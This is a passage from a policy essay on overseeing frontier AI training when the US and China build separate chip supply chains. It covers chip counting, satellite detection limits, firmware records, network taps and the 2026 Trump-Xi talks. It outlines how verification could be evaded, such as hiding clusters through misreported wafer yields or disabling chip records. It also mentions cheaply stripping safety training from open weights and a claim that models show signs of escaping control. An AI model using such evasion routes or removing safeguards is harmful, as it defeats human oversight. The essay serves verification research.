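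Since August 2023, China has also required developers to pass a security assessment and register before they offer most generative AI services to the Chinese public. But the rules don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they leave out the training stage, which Sastry and colleagues think governments need to regulate as well. A model could do harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it.

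New legislation might close this gap. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng, a Chinese news site. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human control and that runaway progress could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on these risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay has no legal force, and the agency's announcement leaves open whether anyone will have the power to halt a training run, but both are some evidence that Beijing cares about the danger.

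Some critics think American policy has made cooperation with these efforts harder. The Cairo Review argues that compute governance began as a way to prevent misuse by anyone but became a way to hold back China, which blocked progress towards shared safety rules. It notes that China presented its own AI safety institute, a network of organisations that test models, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The essay is right that no rules can bind Chinese developers without Beijing's agreement. But it also says that the Trump administration was putting less emphasis on all international safety work, so the chip controls were not the only obstacle.

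Beijing's supervision is a real substitute for Washington's, but it has a serious weakness. The Chinese government wants its developers to catch up, so it may hesitate to stop one that is about to succeed. The American government has the same temptation. In a split world, each government would have to trust the other to resist it.

### A developer with a choice of suppliers

A company in a third country that wants 20,000 H100-equivalents may have to accept a licence, location checks and questions about its customers if it buys from Nvidia. If it buys from Huawei, it avoids all of these unless Beijing sets its own conditions. It could then train a model of GPT-4's size in 39 days.

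The Ascends would cost about a billion dollars more, and few companies would pay that just to avoid an inspection. Those that would are more worrying, because they may have something to hide.

The option to buy Huawei's Ascend chips could weaken oversight even if nobody takes it. American officials who fear losing a customer may drop the conditions the customer dislikes most, and a safety audit is easier to give up than a ban on reselling chips to China. Chatham House warns that when each country makes its own rules, people exploit the gaps between jurisdictions. A second chip supplier with its own rules would widen those gaps.

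### Anyone who downloads the weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

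The decision shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes give up performance for safety. It also shows that the effect can be limited when a model learns so much from ordinary programming. Once the weights are public, users can add back what the developer took out. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single chip and $200, as Sastry and colleagues recount. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger and would cost more to change, but far less than it cost to train.

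Neither government's control over chips reaches these users. Running a single copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the American rule on remote access applies. This would be true even if the whole world bought its chips from Nvidia. American and European companies publish weights too. The last good opportunity for oversight comes before the weights are published, and for a Chinese model, the developer and Beijing have that opportunity. As Chinese developers come to depend less on American chips, Washington has less to offer or withhold when it asks them not to publish.

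Specialised models are even harder to detect. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. By the same arithmetic, 100 H100-equivalents, or about 200 Ascend 950s, could do that in 39 days. A model that could help design a dangerous virus might not need any more computing power than that.

Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large, closely watched clusters to build defences against later misuse of AI on unmonitored chips. Defences against cyberattacks might include finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can look for them with a downloaded model. Epoch AI's October estimate implies that defenders would have six or seven months to do this.

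## Checking an AI agreement when each side makes its own chips

The United States and China could probably verify a limit on the very largest training runs, but only if each let the other's inspectors into its chip factories and data centres. Satellites and outside estimates would miss too much. Having separate chip industries also makes one part of verification harder, because neither country would trust records kept by a chip that the other had designed.

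Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer would train a model above a certain size without passing safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to check that the training each side declared was accurate and within the rules, and that neither side was using undeclared chips. Nuclear inspections already work in a similar way: states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the accounts, and a separate effort looks for secret sites (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

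### Counting chips from the factory onward

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of who owns every AI chip. Inspectors would monitor production lines and track the chips through packaging to their final owners. If a chip went missing, its last holder would be responsible. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the listed chips to check their serial numbers and usage records.

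Inspectors don't need to check many chips to detect a secret training run. If the run used a share q of the listed chips and inspectors checked s of the listed chips, they would have a (1 − q)^s chance of missing every chip involved. For a run that used 1% of the chips, about 230 checks would give a 90% chance of catching at least one. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide and detect a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

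But sampling cannot detect chips that were never on the list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes this point about American chips abroad, and describes an inspection at which a defendant in a court case posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. For Ascend chips, the list would have to start with records from SMIC and Huawei.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart still preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because AI chips are hard to tell apart from other computers at a distance. They judged that physical inspections could begin immediately, but that secure tracking built into the chips was at least two years away.

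### A hidden cluster in SMIC's accounts

Outside estimates of SMIC's production are far too rough to reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei built one over a year from about 196,000 Ascend 950s, it would need:

- 196,000 ÷ 31 working chips per wafer = about 6,300 wafers, or 530 a month, at a 35% yield.
- About 1,400 wafers a month at a 13% yield.

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity range from under 20,000 wafers a month to 60,000. That 40,000-wafer gap is 28 to 75 times what the hidden cluster would need. Estimating Huawei's output directly would not help much either, because the cluster would take about 11% of a year's production, and even an estimate accurate to within 10% could barely reveal it.

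Even an exact count of wafers would not rule out cheating. At 2,900 wafers a month and 177 dies per wafer, SMIC would make about 6.2 million Ascend dies a year. The hidden cluster would need 392,000 working dies, or 6.4% of the total. If SMIC's real yield was 35% and it reported 28.6%, the missing dies would look like ordinary scrap. Inspectors would need to see the test results, count the good dies and watch workers destroy the bad ones.

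Inspectors would also need to know how many chips China already had when the agreement began. Uncertainty about Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory at the start of 2026 by itself amounts to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three hidden clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei, to find existing chips. Inspectors could compare those records with what customers say they bought.

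### Why a short supply chain still helps

Even when each side makes its own chips, a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists SMIC alongside TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and concludes that inspectors could monitor the world's production. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. In China, inspectors would need access to SMIC, Hua Hong and the factories linked to Huawei, plus the memory makers CXMT and XMC.

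Memory records could reveal a hidden cluster that the wafer accounts missed. Huawei would probably build a training cluster from the 950DT, which needs high-bandwidth memory. The 196,000 chips would be about 60% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the records were accurate, the missing memory would be obvious, unless Huawei had used smuggled or stockpiled memory. This check will weaken as CXMT expands.

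A secret factory is a more distant concern. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. But their case for controlling the supply of new chips depends on TSMC, ASML's EUV machines and three foreign memory makers. SMIC makes AI dies without EUV, so inspectors in China would have to track DUV machines as well.

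ASML knows where it delivered its machines, but Chinese ones could be harder to trace. A single Chinese immersion machine, if it were as good as ASML's, could print roughly 2,200 wafers a month, more than the hidden cluster would need. The factory would still need many other tools and skilled workers, so Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right for now. An agreement could set up a register of Chinese lithography machines while their makers still build only a handful a year.

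China would want the same access to the American side's suppliers, which would mean inspecting TSMC in Taiwan, an island Beijing claims as its own. Neutral inspectors might be easier for everyone to accept. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends that neutral authorities check production between rivals, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips.

### How small a data centre inspectors could find

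Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres of that size need large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. The estimate is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long data centres of different sizes would take to reach these limits if the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed.

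| H100-equivalents | How visible the site is | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 13 months | 11 years | More than 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's | 39 days | 13 months | More than 100 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites | 4 days | 39 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal | 9 hours | 4 days | 13 months |

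A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴, which a developer could exceed in just over a year with a single container of chips. But better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a limit high enough to verify easily may gradually stop covering dangerous models.

Deliberate concealment makes even large data centres harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden underwater site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be feasible only under demanding conditions, and that combining several detection methods works best for finding one.

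Governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks, a national security website, compares this to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. They signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could likewise be limited to training runs too large to hide.

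### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips have been doing. Shavit proposes this method:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, copies the part of the model held in memory and stores a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
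3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask for the matching transcripts.
4. On a small group of computers that both sides trust, they repeat parts of the training to check that each transcript is genuine.
5. They test whether the run followed the rules, without taking the data or the model away.

Researchers have no proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a good fake. The method also depends on the company that writes the firmware, and Shavit warns that a chipmaker could conspire with a chip's owner to disable the records. Nvidia and the Chinese owners of its chips would be on opposite sides of the agreement, but Huawei writes the firmware for Ascend chips and also trains its own models, so it could be both chipmaker and owner. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Google. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in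 the H20.

Baker and colleagues think untrusted supply chains are a particular problem for checking an agreement between the United States and China. The history of arms control suggests a quick solution is unlikely. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. But in decades of talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust.

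Separate monitoring devices are therefore more promising. Baker and colleagues suggest power sensors and network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between machines. Both sides could examine the simple, open designs and attach the devices to both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of its upfront price. Tapping all the traffic between chips would be much harder and would probably require Huawei and Nvidia to redesign some of their networking hardware.

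Having two kinds of chip also complicates the tests, because an American inspector might not trust the results when an Ascend chip repeats a training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, but moving from Huawei's CANN software to Nvidia's CUDA takes work, and the results would match only approximately.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the links between groups of chips so that each group can run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups cannot train a large model together. They give the example of a group of 128 chips, but 128 Nvidia B300s have the same rated 4-bit speed as 864 Ascend 950s. China would probably reject a limit on the number of chips in each group, so negotiators might have to limit each group's computing power instead.

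The table shows whose cooperation each method needs.

| Method | What it can show | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large data centres | Nobody |
| Counting chips from the factory | How many chips exist and who has them | Foundries, memory makers and chip designers |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Data-centre operators |
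| Records kept by the chip | What each chip computed | The chip designer, which writes the firmware |
| Sensors and outside network taps | Whether activity matches what the operator declared | Data-centre operators |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer described it honestly | The developer |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any kind of violation | Employees, and a government that lets them speak |

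Whistleblowers could help even before the technical methods are ready. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a government could choose a smaller, loyal team and watch it closely.

### Chips as leverage for safety terms

Some researchers think Washington could trade access to American chips for inspections. Shavit suggests that the United States might be able to reverse some of its chip restrictions if it and China agreed on permitted uses and could verify them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent, since many countries gained access to civilian nuclear technology while accepting inspections.

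The United States can still offer Chinese companies valuable access to overseas compute. Moonshot forecasts slower releases without it. Under the new American rule, officials could license a Chinese company's rentals on the condition that it declare its large training runs and let inspectors check them. Such a deal would cover only the rented chips, unless Beijing also agreed to open data centres that use Ascend chips to inspectors.

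The opposing view is that Beijing will accept limits only once it no longer depends on American chips. If it signed earlier, Washington could punish a violation by cutting off compute, while China could not do the same to American developers. Chinese leaders might also fear that limits would lock in the American lead. Baker and colleagues note that Beijing has already retreated from stricter AI safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On this view, the missile inspections between Washington and Moscow are the better precedent, because each side had its own weapons and could inspect the other's.

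Beijing's decision to hold back H200s in 2026 supports this view, because it shows China will give up a lot of compute to avoid dependence. But the decision concerned a commercial sale, so it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a broader deal. China also has some leverage while it waits, since its control of rare earths already makes Washington cautious.

Chatham House doubts the value of chip controls for a different reason. It argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with, and failed to look beyond the current state of AI. It focuses on whether controls can slow China and does not discuss trading chips for safety terms, but two of its criticisms apply to such a trade. The first is that smuggling and more efficient training make legal access less valuable to China, though Moonshot's forecast suggests it would still have some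 value. The second is that Washington changes policy so often that its promises are hard to believe. This may be the more serious problem, because China would have to open its factories in return for access that the next administration could withdraw.

An agreement also depends on what Washington offers. *Article VI*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, presumes that members can buy AI chips but makes no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. Chips last only a few years, whereas a country could leave the treaty and keep using the equipment for much longer. Finished chips are therefore the safest thing to offer, but Beijing has been turning them away.

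High-bandwidth memory might be a better compromise. China asked for easier access to it in 2025, and a supplier that sold it in counted batches would know roughly how many chips Huawei could finish. But these sales would directly increase Huawei's output, so Washington would need to value the inspections highly.

### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to create an AI safety channel, and that the White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more modest result, in which the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other about incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI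 developments".

The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum guardrails" instead of "joint guardrails".

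The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because counting chips can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

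Trump and Xi seemed far apart on broader AI rules on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington tightened its chip controls the same day, when its rule on remote access took effect, but did not publicly link them to safety terms.

Beijing may have its own reasons to accept limits. If China's leaders share the fear of runaway AI expressed in the November Qiushi essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, they might want an agreement even without an offer of chips. But letting foreign inspectors into SMIC would be a much bigger concession than publishing an essay.

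The new dialogue could at least prepare for inspections. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and trying to defeat the monitoring devices before governments rely on them. The two countries could start by testing a power sensor or network tap on a few Nvidia and Ascend servers, without revealing secrets about their leading models.
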